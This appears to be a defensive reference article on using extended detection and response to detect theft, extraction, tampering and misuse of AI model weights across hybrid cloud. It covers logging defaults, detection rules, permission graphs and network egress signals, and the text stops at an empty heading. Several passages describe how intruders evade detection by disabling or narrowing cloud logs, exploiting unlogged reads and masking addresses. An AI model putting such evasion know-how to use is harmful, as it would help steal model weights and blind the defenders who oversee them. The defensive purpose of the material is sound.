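# Extended detection and response across hybrid cloud: detecting AI model compromise and unauthorised data egress

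## What extended detection and response is, and how an AI model can be compromised

Extended detection and response (XDR) is a method of computer defence in which a security team combines records from devices, identities, networks and cloud services, searches the combined records for signs of an attack, and acts on what it finds. These records, called telemetry, include logs, traffic counts and lists of the programs that ran on a machine. Combining them matters because an attack often looks harmless in any one source. For example, someone might log in with a valid password from a new city, a program might read a very large file, and a server might send more data than usual to an outside address. Each of these happens every day in a big company, but all three within an hour on one account are worth investigating.

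Companies that build large AI models use the method mainly to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can usually run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (fragments of words) from existing weights.

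The weights are harder to guard because they often don't stay in one building. Developers work in a hybrid cloud, partly in their own data centres and partly in one or more clouds that they rent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company had in place by May 2025, including detection software on staff devices, central logging with automated analysis, network intrusion detection, decoy systems to lure intruders, and early limits on egress, the flow of data out of a protected environment.

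### The tools that XDR joins

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors individual machines through a small program, called an agent, installed on each laptop or server. The agent records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. It sends this record to a console, where an analyst can stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network. Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, named the category "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" after long discussion with vendors and customers, and by 2015 the industry had shortened it to EDR. He included "threat" because the tools looked for more than malware. He conceded that some readers would take "endpoint" to mean workstations and not servers, but accepted the imprecision to keep the name short. This ambiguity is a bit more awkward for AI models, because their weights are stored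 on servers.

Cisco (2020) quotes Gartner's definition of network detection and response (NDR) tools, which analyse raw traffic or flow records (summaries of which machines communicated and how much data they exchanged), build a baseline of normal behaviour, and raise an alert when traffic departs from it. They cover traffic between an organisation's own machines and traffic entering or leaving its network. Gartner called this market "network traffic analysis" in 2019 and renamed it a year later.

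Security information and event management (SIEM) is the name for central log collection. According to TechTarget's *The history, evolution and current state of SIEM*, Gartner coined the term in 2005 for a merger of two older product types, one for managing security information and one for managing security events. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that the platform gathers logs from across a network into one place, compares them with a baseline of normal business activity, and uses rules to decide which departures trigger alerts. Much of the work is clerical because products record the same data differently. One writes "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress", and clocks run in different time zones. Until someone reconciles these differences, the platform cannot match one machine's log with another's. A SIEM only raises alerts,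 while a companion product, security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), automates the response by running prepared "playbooks" that quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a credential.

XDR combines detection across all these sources with response in one product. *XDR Defined*, from the research firm Forrester, describes it as an outgrowth of EDR that starts with endpoint detections and adds data from network tools, email security, cloud security, and identity and access management (IAM), the rules for what each person, program or machine may do. Security teams had tried to get the same result by feeding endpoint data into a SIEM, but Forrester found that these attempts had mixed success, used a lot of resources and produced many false alarms.

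Accounts of the origin of the term "XDR" differ slightly. Palo Alto Networks' *XDR Gains Traction as Customers, Analysts, Vendors Embrace New Category* (2019) credits the company's founder, Nir Zuk, with calling for the category in 2018, and the company released what it billed as the first such product in February 2019. The X replaced the E of EDR to signal that detection now went beyond the endpoint. An analyst at ZK Research believes he was the first analyst to use the term, also in 2018, and adds that vendors have distorted its meaning ever since. According to IDC (2025), the concept was gaining traction slightly earlier, in late 2017.

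### What is agreed and what is a label

The function of XDR is much older than its name. *A system for distributed intrusion detection* (1991), a conference paper from the University of California, Davis, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and two partners, proposed a manager program on every host, another for every local network, and a central manager in one secure place that would correlate their reports to detect intrusions. This design resembles XDR in outline but lacks the automated response. In *DIDS Distributed Intrusion Detection System*, Snapp described a prototype on the same plan and reported favourable first results in following one person across a network when that person has a different user name on each computer, a problem that hybrid clouds have since made worse.

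Authorities agree that XDR collects records from many kinds of system, correlates them, detects attacks and responds. They differ on what the product must include and where it must run. Forrester calls XDR a cloud-native platform, and Palo Alto Networks required a single cloud-based product. Gartner's *Extended Detection and Response (XDR) Reviews and Ratings* allows delivery on the customer's own premises but requires the product to include the vendor's own sensors. This disagreement matters in practice to a developer that keeps its weights in its own data centre and would rather not send detailed records of that data centre to someone else's cloud.

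The distinction between XDR and SIEM has also changed. Forrester once saw the core difference this way: XDR anchored its detections to the endpoint, while a SIEM applied analytics to a large pool of data. In its vendor comparison, Forrester (2026) added identity and cloud as detection surfaces in their own right and judged that replacing a SIEM, once an experimental feature of XDR products, had become a reality. Microsoft, for instance, had combined its XDR and SIEM products in one interface for analysts. Forrester uses "hybrid XDR" to mean a product that relies on other vendors' tools for part of its telemetry, so the term is unrelated to hybrid cloud.

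Protecting a model depends on joining the right records quickly, whether an XDR product does this or analysts do it by hand. An XDR licence therefore doesn't protect a model if the company has no records from its checkpoint storage.

### One model and its many copies

Take an imaginary developer that trains a model in its own data centre, serves customers from there and from a rented cloud, and lets a partner offer the model from the partner's cloud. If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, the weights fill two terabytes. (RAND likewise assumes that leading models take up terabytes.)

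During training, the weights are spread across the memory of many processors. The training software periodically stores a checkpoint, a saved state from which the run can resume after a fault. A run that saves twice a day for three months leaves about 180 checkpoints unless someone deletes the old ones, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. Storage administrators may replicate the checkpoints to a second site. Researchers copy some into their own working areas to test them or fine-tune them (train them further on narrower material). People may guard these copies less carefully because they are not yet the product.

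The version that passes review goes into a model registry, a catalogue of approved versions. The registry usually stores a hash with each version, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. From the registry, the weights go to the inference servers, which hold them and produce the model's answers. To serve a large public, the operator loads the weights onto many groups of servers in both places, and may leave a file on local disk so that a restarted server doesn't have to fetch it again. Engineers also make compressed versions to save memory. Halving the numerical precision halves the model's size and the time it takes to copy out. Another full copy goes to the partner.

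RAND distinguishes much the same settings: training, research, internal deployment, public access through an API, and deployment on premises run by a separate organisation. It warns that additional, less secure copies of a model are an attack vector, since a thief needs only one, and it treats centralising all copies on a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls.

The developer can see less at each step along the same path. In its own data centre it can log anything, down to the hardware. In the rented cloud the provider runs the underlying machines and gives the customer an audit log, a record of who did what to which resource, and when. In the partner's cloud the developer receives whatever the agreement provides. Anthropic requires partners to match its own controls, including audit logging, integrity verification, protection against insiders and an approval step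 for model deployments. But a requirement to keep an audit log does not by itself give the developer's analysts a live feed of it, and a theft from the partner's copy of the model would show up first in the partner's records.

### Four kinds of compromise

Model compromise covers four events, which differ in what the attacker ends up with.

Weight theft occurs when a copy of a model's weights ends up in a place, or with a person, that the owner has not authorised to hold it. This definition applies however the copier got access and whatever happens to the original. The original normally stays where it was, so nobody discovers the theft by finding something missing. RAND noted in 2024 that one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably a second, had already leaked irreversibly.

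Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The attacker gets an imitation, which may be good or poor, without accessing the weights. RAND lists "model extraction" and "model distillation" as separate vectors, while others call the same practice distillation when it happens without permission.

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, or to the files and code that determine how it behaves when it runs. It can happen without any data leaving the organisation.

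Use with stolen access means running the model where it is already deployed, with someone else's key, password or session. The attacker can get answers from the model until the owner revokes the credential. If the attacker also uses a stolen key for extraction, both terms apply.

Training data can also leak, either as files or, less obviously, in the model's answers. Customer prompts can leak from inference servers, caches, or the stores where an operator keeps conversations to check for misuse. Monitoring logs that contain prompts add slightly to this risk because they are another copy. Unauthorised egress therefore only partly overlaps with model compromise. Weight theft is both, tampering can happen without egress, and the loss of customer prompts leaves the model unchanged.

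| Loss | What the outsider gains | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | A copy that runs anywhere | A read of very large files; a new copy in storage; an outbound transfer close to the size of the weights |
| Model extraction | An imitation | Many queries, or unusually systematic ones, from one account or a group of accounts |
| Tampering | Influence over the owner's own model | A write to storage or registry; a hash that no longer matches; perhaps altered answers |
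| Use with stolen access | Answers, at another's expense | A valid credential at an odd hour, place or volume; an unexpected bill |
| Loss of training data | The data, or fragments of it | Reads of the data store and an outbound transfer; for recited data, only the text of the answer |
| Loss of customer prompts | Other people's conversations | Reads of prompt stores or caches; a debugging session on an inference server |

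The traces in the last column exist only if someone switched on the logging beforehand, and most of them also occur in legitimate work.

### Cases that strain the definitions

An engineer with permission to read a model's weights may copy them to a company workspace, as the job requires. If the engineer then copies them to a personal account with the same cloud provider, the second copy is weight theft, because permission to read the weights is not permission to hold them elsewhere. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it includes an engineer who only wanted to finish some work at home. This theft is hard to detect in the records because the engineer reads the weights every day, the transfer may stay inside the provider's network without crossing an edge that the company monitors, and the log of the receiving account belongs to the engineer.

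The risk that an insider steals the weights grows with the number of people who can read them. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, imagined fifty employees, each of whom the company is 98 per cent confident won't steal the weights. If the fifty decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent is an illustration that nobody has measured, but it is hard to pick a realistic figure that would make the risk negligible with fifty employees.

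In the planned replication to the partner's cloud, a service account reads two terabytes at three in the morning and sends them to another organisation. The transfer is authorised, but its volume, destination and timing look like weight theft. The approval that distinguishes it from theft is probably held in a ticketing system that produces no security telemetry. To tell the two apart, a defender has to add the approval to the joined record and check that the approved destination matches the one in the traffic, because an intruder who knows the schedule could change the address and let the rest run as planned. If someone at the partner makes a further copy that the agreement does not allow, that is also weight theft, and the developer may have no record of it.

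A model can also repeat private training data in its answers. For example, a customer with a paid account might ask an ordinary question and receive a stranger's medical letter. This is unauthorised egress of training data, but it is not a model compromise in any of the four senses, because no one stole the weights, trained an imitation, altered a file or borrowed a password. The data leaves through the channel the operator provides for answers, so endpoint, network and identity records will all look normal. Only comparing the answer with the training data would reveal the loss, and that is a job more for filters on the model's output than for XDR as vendors sell it.

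### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether the traces are enough depends on how well the attacker can avoid leaving them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers' operations into five classes, each with a matching security level (SL).

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
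- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year.
- SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it.

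Anthropic's May 2025 protections were designed for roughly the middle of this range. They covered criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who target the company specifically.

RAND also lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups. Some are common security problems, such as unpatched software, stolen credentials and badly configured systems. Others involve suppliers, bribery and extortion, physical entry, or signals that leak from the hardware. Five are specific to AI. Eight of the 38 are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. These feasibility ratings are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The study directly covers only weight theft and extraction, because it leaves out the theft of training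 data, tampering, and the misuse of legitimate interfaces.

Monitoring in RAND's benchmarks starts at SL1 with an access log. SL2 adds logging of every sensitive interaction and tracking of weight copies across the network. SL3 adds automated anomaly detection and regular manual review, and SL4 adds hardware protection for the monitoring logs. RAND's overview of SL5 has no new monitoring measures. It mostly adds isolation, restriction and guarding, which is a hint that RAND's experts had limited trust in detection against the strongest states.

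### The argument for monitoring

People who buy or recommend XDR for this purpose rely on a chain of reasoning they seldom write out. The version here was written for this reference, not taken from a vendor or agency.

1. Every theft of a model touches systems that keep records.
2. Those records reach the defender intact.
3. The defender can tell them from the records of normal work.
4. The defender does so, and acts, before the loss is complete.

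Therefore monitoring can stop the theft.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true of the same theft. If each were true of 90% of thefts, independently of the others, all four would be true of about two-thirds. Assuming independence is also generous, because an attacker skilled enough to delete a log is probably also good at looking normal, so the failures are likely to occur together in the thefts that matter most.

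The premise that every theft touches a system that records activity is the most plausible one, since weights are files on computers and computers keep logs. Its weak point is the word "every", because RAND's list includes an armed break-in, and it is unclear which log would record someone removing a disk from a server that has already lost power.

Records can be incomplete because some machines don't send their logs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, which check who may log in, and so has a blind spot at the other two. Intruders also modify and delete logs to stay hidden. Sending copies to a central store immediately helps with this.

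The engineer and the partner cloud make it hard to tell theft from legitimate work. Attackers know this and often use an organisation's own administrative tools instead of malware, a practice called living off the land. A defender can tighten the rules to catch them, but this produces more alerts about innocent colleagues. The Directorate warns that analysts who get too many false alerts start to miss real ones or respond late.

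The premise about time applies differently to each kind of compromise. Weight theft is complete only when the last necessary piece of the file has left, so a large file gives the defender more time to intervene. Extraction has no such endpoint, because the imitation improves with every answer, and a defender who intervenes partway only stops it from improving further. Tampering is complete, for practical purposes, once the altered model starts to answer customers, though the owner can still restore a clean version. There is no such remedy for stolen weights, because they run on the thief's own machines, where the developer collects no telemetry and has no access to revoke.

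## Signals from identities and permissions

A thief who wants model weights from a rented cloud usually has to request the files under some identity. The provider checks the identity, allows or refuses the request, and may log it. A good log entry can reveal the theft while the copying is still under way, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't log most reads of stored files unless the customer changes the default settings.

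### How a cloud decides whether to allow a request

Each identity in a cloud account represents a person or program. A policy is a rule that allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, such as reading the files in one storage bucket. A role is a set of permissions that an identity can take on temporarily. When an identity takes on a role, the cloud issues a credential that expires after a set time, often an hour. Training jobs commonly get access this way, and so can programs in a company's own data centre if its identity system is linked to the cloud's.

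*Policy evaluation logic* (AWS, 2025) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) decides whether to allow a request. AWS first authenticates the sender, although a few services, including its file storage service S3, accept some anonymous requests. It then determines which policies apply and evaluates them together. By default, AWS refuses any request that no policy explicitly allows, except those from the account's root user, which has full access. An explicit denial overrides any permission.

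Within one account, a policy attached to either the user or the bucket is enough to allow a read. Organisation-wide policies and permissions boundaries (caps on what a user can do) only restrict what the user's own policy grants. If an engineer's own policy doesn't mention the checkpoint bucket but the bucket's policy grants her read access by name, she can read every checkpoint, and an auditor who reviews only the engineers' policies will miss it.

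### What the providers record by default

Cloud logs separate changes to settings, such as creating a machine or giving someone a role, from operations on stored data, such as reading a file. Stealing model weights mostly involves reading files, which falls in the second category.

According to AWS's *Logging data events*, AWS doesn't record reads of files in S3 unless the customer turns on this logging, which costs extra. Customers can limit the cost by choosing which actions to log. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* adds that these reads don't appear in the free event history, which shows recent activity without any setup. To record them, the customer needs a trail, a continuous log that AWS delivers to a storage bucket.

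The defaults are similar on other clouds. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* lists BigQuery, the company's database for large-scale analysis, as the only exception. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the default log typically leaves out reads, according to *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. A customer who wants more detail has to create a separate setting for each resource, as *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* explains, so a new storage account has no read log until someone creates that setting.

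| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings | On | On; customers can't disable it | On; customers can't alter entries |
| Reads of stored files | Off | Off, except in BigQuery | Off |
| How long changes stay | 90 days in the free history; indefinitely in a trail | 400 days | 90 days |
| How long reads stay, once logged | Indefinitely in a trail | 30 days unless the customer chooses otherwise | As long as the customer chooses |

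In a cloud account on default settings, the storage service doesn't record each read, although it could. The argument for monitoring assumed that every theft touches systems that keep records, which is false here for the most important step, reading the data.

A developer can fix this by paying for the logs, although it should be careful with standard advice. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends read logging where possible because it helps Google's support staff with troubleshooting, but suggests leaving it out of development projects to save money. That is sensible for a company whose development projects hold test data, but an AI developer's researchers may keep working copies of checkpoints there.

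Encryption can provide a backup trace. If a developer encrypts its checkpoints with a key from AWS's key service, reading them also requires decryption. According to AWS's *Logging management events*, a trail records decryption by default as a management event (AWS's name for settings changes and similar requests). Customers can exclude these entries, and some will because there are so many. S3 can reuse one key across many files, which leaves fewer entries to find.

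Google Cloud says it keeps records of settings changes for a fixed 400 days, but keeps records of reads for only 30 days unless the customer sets a longer period. If a developer using these defaults discovers an intruder after two months, it can still see which roles the intruder gained, but not which files the intruder read at the start.

Log entries also take time to arrive. AWS typically delivers one within five minutes of the request. Microsoft lists delays of 3 to 10 minutes for detailed resource logs and 3 to 20 minutes for settings changes. Two terabytes of weights take about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection, so with a ten-minute delay, an attacker could copy more than a third of them before any detection rule runs.

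Newly enabled logs take even longer to arrive. A new Azure diagnostic setting should start delivering data within 90 minutes. For identity logs, Microsoft tells customers to expect a 24-hour delay before data appears in a new SIEM, and up to three days in Microsoft's own analysis workspace. A team that turns on logging because it suspects an intruder may have nothing to look at on the first day.

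### A stolen training credential, step by step

Suppose an intruder has obtained the credential of one of the imaginary developer's training jobs. The newest checkpoint is in an AWS bucket as 400 files of five gigabytes each, or two terabytes. The developer has set up a trail and turned on read logging for the bucket. The entries below are simplified but use AWS's own action names.

| Time | What the intruder does | Log entry | Recorded without read logging? |
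|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Tests the credential from an outside address | `GetCallerIdentity`, identity `training-job`, address 203.0.113.50 | Yes |
| 02:14 | Takes on a wider role | `AssumeRole`, identity `training-job`, role `storage-maintenance` | Yes |
| 02:16 | Lists the files | `ListObjects`, role `storage-maintenance`, bucket `checkpoints` | No |
| 02:17 to 02:44 | Reads every file | `GetObject`, at least 400 entries, same role and bucket | No |

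From 02:14 the intruder acts under the role's name with a new temporary key. A rule that follows only the name `training-job` therefore misses everything that matters. The `AssumeRole` entry contains the new key's identifier, and the rule has to use this to connect the reads to the original credential. In plain terms it might look like this:

```
WHEN a program identity sends a request
     from a network it has not used in the last 30 days
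AND  within 60 minutes it takes on a role
     it has not used in the last 30 days
AND  within 60 minutes that role reads 50 or more different files
     in a bucket that holds checkpoints
THEN raise an alert with the address, the role and the files
```

The alert counts distinct files rather than log entries, because download tools split large files into pieces and each piece can produce its own entry. Copying the checkpoint in eight-megabyte pieces would produce 250,000 entries. If the intruder copies one file at a time and entries take five minutes to arrive, the alert comes about eight minutes after the first read, when a little under a third of the checkpoint has been copied.

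The same sequence also occurs when nothing is wrong. If one region runs short of processors, the team may move the training run to another. The job then starts from new addresses, uses a role created for the new region, and reads every file of the latest checkpoint, which it needs to resume. Backup tests and storage migrations look much the same. A calendar of planned moves would help identify these cases, but it won't include emergency recoveries.

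An intruder working inside the training cluster never meets the unfamiliar-network condition. On some clouds, the logs may also omit the caller's address. Google Cloud, for example, records only "gce-internal-ip" when a file is read by another organisation's virtual machine that has no external address. An intruder can therefore hide their address by renting a machine from the same provider, but the label is a clue if no outside organisation should be reading the bucket.

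### Comparing activity with the past

AWS offers a tool that learns the usual volume of requests in an account and region and flags departures from this baseline, such as a burst of permission changes or more frequent reads from storage. The baseline adapts as workloads change. The tool is better suited to AWS's example, a faulty script that calls a database in an endless loop, than to theft of model weights. A few hundred extra reads hardly show in an account where training jobs make millions, and if an intruder copies slowly for weeks, the copying becomes part of the baseline.

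A narrower method compares each person with their own habits. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025), a post on a Microsoft security blog, provides search queries that analysts can run in Microsoft's XDR product. One detects heavy use of AI services at night or at weekends. Because the logs use universal time, the query estimates each user's time zone by assuming that their busiest hour over the past 60 days was 2 p.m. local time.

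As published, though, the query applies the time zone correction backwards. In winter, a New York worker whose busiest hour is 2 p.m. is most active at 19:00 UTC. The query adds the five-hour difference instead of subtracting it, so it places that hour at midnight and treats ordinary afternoon work as suspicious night work. The post warns that the time zones are approximate and sensibly advises analysts to validate the query in their own workspace.

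Even a corrected query wouldn't help much with programs. Raae_ and Chavarria justify it by noting that people, unlike scripts, need sleep, but training jobs are designed to run all night. Hundreds of machines may share one program identity, and their addresses change whenever the cloud replaces a machine. The program's behaviour can also change completely when an engineer deploys a new version. An analyst who sees an odd login can phone the employee, but only the team that owns a service account can answer questions about it, and the analyst may be unable to find out which team that is.

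Some programs are easier to profile than any person. A replication job that reads the same bucket at 3 a.m. every night and writes to one destination has a very narrow baseline, so anything else it does is worth checking. The identities that researchers use for experiments are harder to profile because experiments vary, and these identities often have access to checkpoints.

### Permission graphs and decoy credentials

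A permission graph helps a defender judge a read of the weights by showing who could have made it. Its points are identities, roles, machines and buckets, and a line runs from one point to another when the first gives control of the second. A line can represent the ability to take on a role, edit a policy or log in to the machine that stores a key. Following the lines backwards from the checkpoint bucket identifies everyone who could reach the weights, including people who would need several steps.

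More people can usually get access to the model weights than the storage bucket's own policy shows. Suppose 12 people can read the bucket directly, and 30 more can edit a policy or log in to a machine that would give them access. An estimate of insider risk based only on the 12 would leave out most of the people who could steal the weights.

A graph built only from cloud policies misses some of the routes an attacker can take. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe an attack that starts when an employee falls for a phishing message. The attacker uses the company's internal directory to gain broader permissions, moves to a machine-learning engineer's workstation, and takes the cloud access tokens stored there. The cloud policies cover only the last link, from the engineer to the model. The graph also needs constant updates,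 but these take little effort because cloud platforms record permission changes by default.

Hawkins and Thompson, of IBM's attack-simulation team X-Force Red, list the places where attackers commonly find credentials, including file shares, intranet sites and users' workstations. A defender can leave a decoy credential in the same places. The decoy belongs to an identity that no program or person uses, so the defender can set an alert on any use of it without a baseline of normal activity.

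The logs a decoy credential produces depend on the provider. Google Cloud may hide the caller's email address in the log when it denies a request to read data, unless the caller is a service account, so a decoy there should belong to a service account. AWS records a management event when someone tests a decoy key with `GetCallerIdentity`, but it records an attempt to read a file with the key only if read logging is on. False alarms come mainly from colleagues who find the key and try it, and from tools that scan for exposed secrets and test them. The main weakness of a decoy is that it catches only people who go looking for credentials, and an engineer who already has a working key has no reason to touch it.

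### Approved access as a signal

Anthropic had introduced two-party control of model weights by May 2025. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic describes the system mainly as protection, because a single hijacked account is less likely to expose the weights, but says it also improves detection signals and makes access to the weights easier to monitor.

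Such a system can record who asked for access, why, who approved it and when the permission ends, which gives detection something definite to compare each read with. With those records, a read without an approved request is suspicious in itself, regardless of the time or how often that person has read the file before. So is a read after the permission has expired, or an approval that came from the same laptop as the request. A rule based on these records would fire on the first file of a theft, whereas the rule in the worked example fires only on the fiftieth.

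But the worked example involves a program, and Anthropic's description covers employees. Training jobs and inference servers load weights at all hours, and people who had to approve each load would soon approve without looking. A developer could instead have its deployment system write a record whenever it starts a job that should load weights, and treat any load without a record as unapproved. An intruder who controls the deployment system would defeat this check. Two-party control also does not fully address the risk from permitted insiders. Anthropic's 2025 protections left "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and its definition of that group included anyone who could request access to systems that process weights.

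### Machine-learning platforms

Many companies train and deploy models on a machine-learning operations (MLOps) platform, a service that holds the training data, the finished models and the tools for running them. Hawkins and Thompson showed how an attacker with valid credentials could steal models from Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI, and private datasets from BigML. They also reported that public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms were lacking, so a company could not assume that a monitoring product would recognise such an attack.

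The attacks leave records where logging is on. An intruder first confirms that the credential works, then lists the projects, datasets or models that it can reach. To copy a model from Vertex AI, the intruder has the platform export it to a storage bucket, then downloads the files from there. A defender should therefore see a quick series of list requests, an export, new files in a bucket, and reads of those files. By default, Google Cloud does not log the writes and reads in the bucket, so the export request may be the only trace of the copying. Azure's default log typically omits the listing as well.

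The shortage of public detection rules has eased, but unevenly. Hawkins and Thompson published guidance on writing rules along with their research. AWS now offers optional logging for dozens of operations in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The queries that Raae_ and Chavarria published in November 2025 cover employees who may be sending sensitive files to outside chatbots, heavy use at odd hours, and use that looks automated. None of the three covers someone listing the models on a platform and exporting one, so a defender who relied on these queries would still have to write a rule to detect weight theft from these platforms.

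### Stolen access to run models

The Microsoft queries are more useful against "LLMjacking", in which someone steals cloud credentials to run large language models at the owner's expense. Raae_ and Chavarria call the resulting problem "wallet abuse" and advise companies to treat spending quotas and rate limits as security controls, as important as firewalls. A quota caps the loss even if every detection rule fails. Without one, a company may not notice the theft until the monthly bill arrives.

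Their detection thresholds are harder to rely on. The night-time query gives its highest risk score to an account with more than 1,000 requests and 100,000 tokens in the off-hours of a month. Generating 100,000 tokens costs less than 50 cents at RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand, so a legitimate program could easily reach the top score.

The query for automated use has the opposite problem, because it can put an attacker near the bottom of a list sorted by risk. It labels an account "Low - Likely Automation" if the account sends at least 50 requests an hour to one service from one address, with few long requests and little variety in client software. A company's own scripts fit this pattern, but so does an attacker using a forgotten key from a single server.

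### Valid accounts, disabled logs and unlogged reads

All of Hawkins and Thompson's attacks start from a valid credential, so the provider's access check works as designed and the log shows a real employee or program acting within its permissions. Only context, such as a new address, a missing approval or an unusual sequence of actions, can show that something is wrong, and a patient intruder can make much of that context look normal.

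An intruder with administrative rights can also interfere with the logs. On AWS, they can stop or delete a trail, which ends the record of reads, though the free history still shows 90 days of settings changes. Less conspicuously, they can leave the trail running but remove the checkpoint bucket from what it records, or change the permissions on the bucket that receives the log files so that AWS can't deliver them. On Azure, deleting one diagnostic setting stops the detailed logs for the resource it covers.

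The providers record changes to logging settings by default, so an alert on any reduction in logging is one of the most useful rules a developer can have. It rarely fires in normal work if few people are allowed to change the settings. The alert still arrives minutes after the change, and reads made in between are not logged.

Some reads leave no audit log entry even when nobody has tampered with the logs. Google Cloud does not write audit logs for access to resources that anyone can open without logging in, which Google says protects users' identities. If an engineer makes a checkpoint bucket public by mistake, the audit log can show the permission change but not who downloaded the weights afterwards. An investigator would have to look for evidence of the download in other records, such as the volume of data that left the bucket.

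## Signals from the network, and limits on outbound data

A thief who leaves no entry in the storage log still has to move the model weights over a network, unless someone carries a disk out of the building. Routers, name servers and gateways along the way keep their own records, which an intruder who controls an inference server can't easily edit because they are on other machines. These records contain much less detail than an audit log, though, and rarely show what was in the traffic.

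### What network records contain

Flow records, which network detection tools analyse, are like an itemised phone bill. Each record lists the addresses of two machines, the port numbers (which usually indicate the type of service), the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. Flow records leave out the content, so they are small enough for a company to keep months of them. The big cloud providers also offer them for rented machines, but customers generally have to turn them on, as they do with read logs.

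Domain name system (DNS) logs add the names behind the addresses. A program that contacts a server by name first looks up its numerical address in DNS, and the log records which machine looked up which name and when. An inference server that looks up a file-sharing site is worth investigating even if the connection then fails. An intruder can skip the lookup by using the numerical address directly, but a server that contacts an address it never looked up is also unusual.

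Intruders sometimes smuggle data out through DNS lookups by putting pieces of it into the names they look up. One name can carry roughly 150 bytes, which is plenty for a password, but a terabyte of model weights would take almost seven billion lookups.

An outbound proxy is a server that makes web requests on behalf of other machines. If the firewall blocks every other route out, all web traffic has to pass through the proxy, which can refuse unknown destinations and log the rest. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally record the destination's name, the timing and the size, but not the content. Some companies have the proxy decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. This reveals the content, but it also makes passwords and customer prompts readable on the proxy, and a file that the intruder encrypted before sending stays unreadable.

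In a rented cloud, encryption can also hide who owns the destination. A thief's storage bucket may share IP addresses with the developer's own, and one common URL format puts the bucket's name in the path, which is encrypted. The flow record then shows two terabytes going to the provider's storage service, as it would for a backup. Some clouds let customers restrict their machines to buckets in approved accounts, which is more useful here than an alarm that cannot distinguish the two buckets.

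### Alarms on volume, destination and timing

A volume alarm compares the bytes a machine sends with its usual amount. How much it catches depends heavily on how finely the defender sets the baseline. Suppose an inference server sends up to 2 GB an hour at midday and 0.2 GB at four in the morning. A single threshold of 3 GB an hour lets an intruder send another 2.8 GB an hour at night without an alert, while a separate threshold for each hour of the day allows far less.

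Destination alarms go off when a machine contacts an address or country for the first time, or a domain name registered in the last week. They work much better for inference servers, which should contact very few destinations, than for researchers' laptops.

Timing alarms check for beaconing, the regular short messages that malicious software sends to its controller to request instructions. A typical pattern is a connection to the same unfamiliar address every 60 seconds. Update checkers also connect at regular intervals, which can cause false alarms, and careful intruders add random delays to avoid detection. But beaconing starts when the intruder gets in, so a timing alarm can fire before the intruder starts copying the weights, which may be days later. A destination alarm can also fire this early if the machine has never contacted the controller's address before.

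These checks are long established. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints a list from NIST, the American standards agency, that includes monitoring for beaconing, comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, strictly checking data formats, and disconnecting outside links except when someone needs them.

### What counters capture in a cluster

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) made small-scale measurements of the traffic that AI work produces. They wanted to know whether network limits could show an outside inspector that a company was running models rather than training them, so they measured traffic between machines inside a cluster, not egress. However, a defender would read the same kind of counters at the edge of the network.

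The cluster had two machines with two processors each. When a model answered requests across both machines, traffic between them averaged about 10 kB a second, with brief spikes as requests arrived. Training traffic averaged about 1 GB a second, roughly 100,000 times as much. Image generation produced the highest sustained inference traffic, with bursts of about 700 kB a second.

Even harmless inference began with a spike that exceeded the proposed limit of 1 MB a second, because the model first had to be loaded onto the processors. Weight theft would produce a similar spike, since it also moves a whole model at once. The defender can't tell the two apart by traffic volume, and again has to compare the transfer with the deployment records.

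The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and the graphs showed five-minute averages. Training sends data in rapid bursts close to the link's capacity, but on the graphs it appears as a flat line at about 2 GB a second. The counter keeps a running total, so no bytes go uncounted, but the pattern within each interval is lost.

This loss of detail hardly matters for a whole model. Sending a terabyte over a 100-gigabit link like theirs takes 80 seconds and would raise the five-minute average to 3.3 GB a second. A smaller file can go unnoticed in the average. A 100 MB file crosses the same link in 8 milliseconds and adds about 330 kB a second to the average, less than half the height of an image-generation burst. Researchers often store the results of fine-tuning in add-on files of about that size.

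### Matching the content

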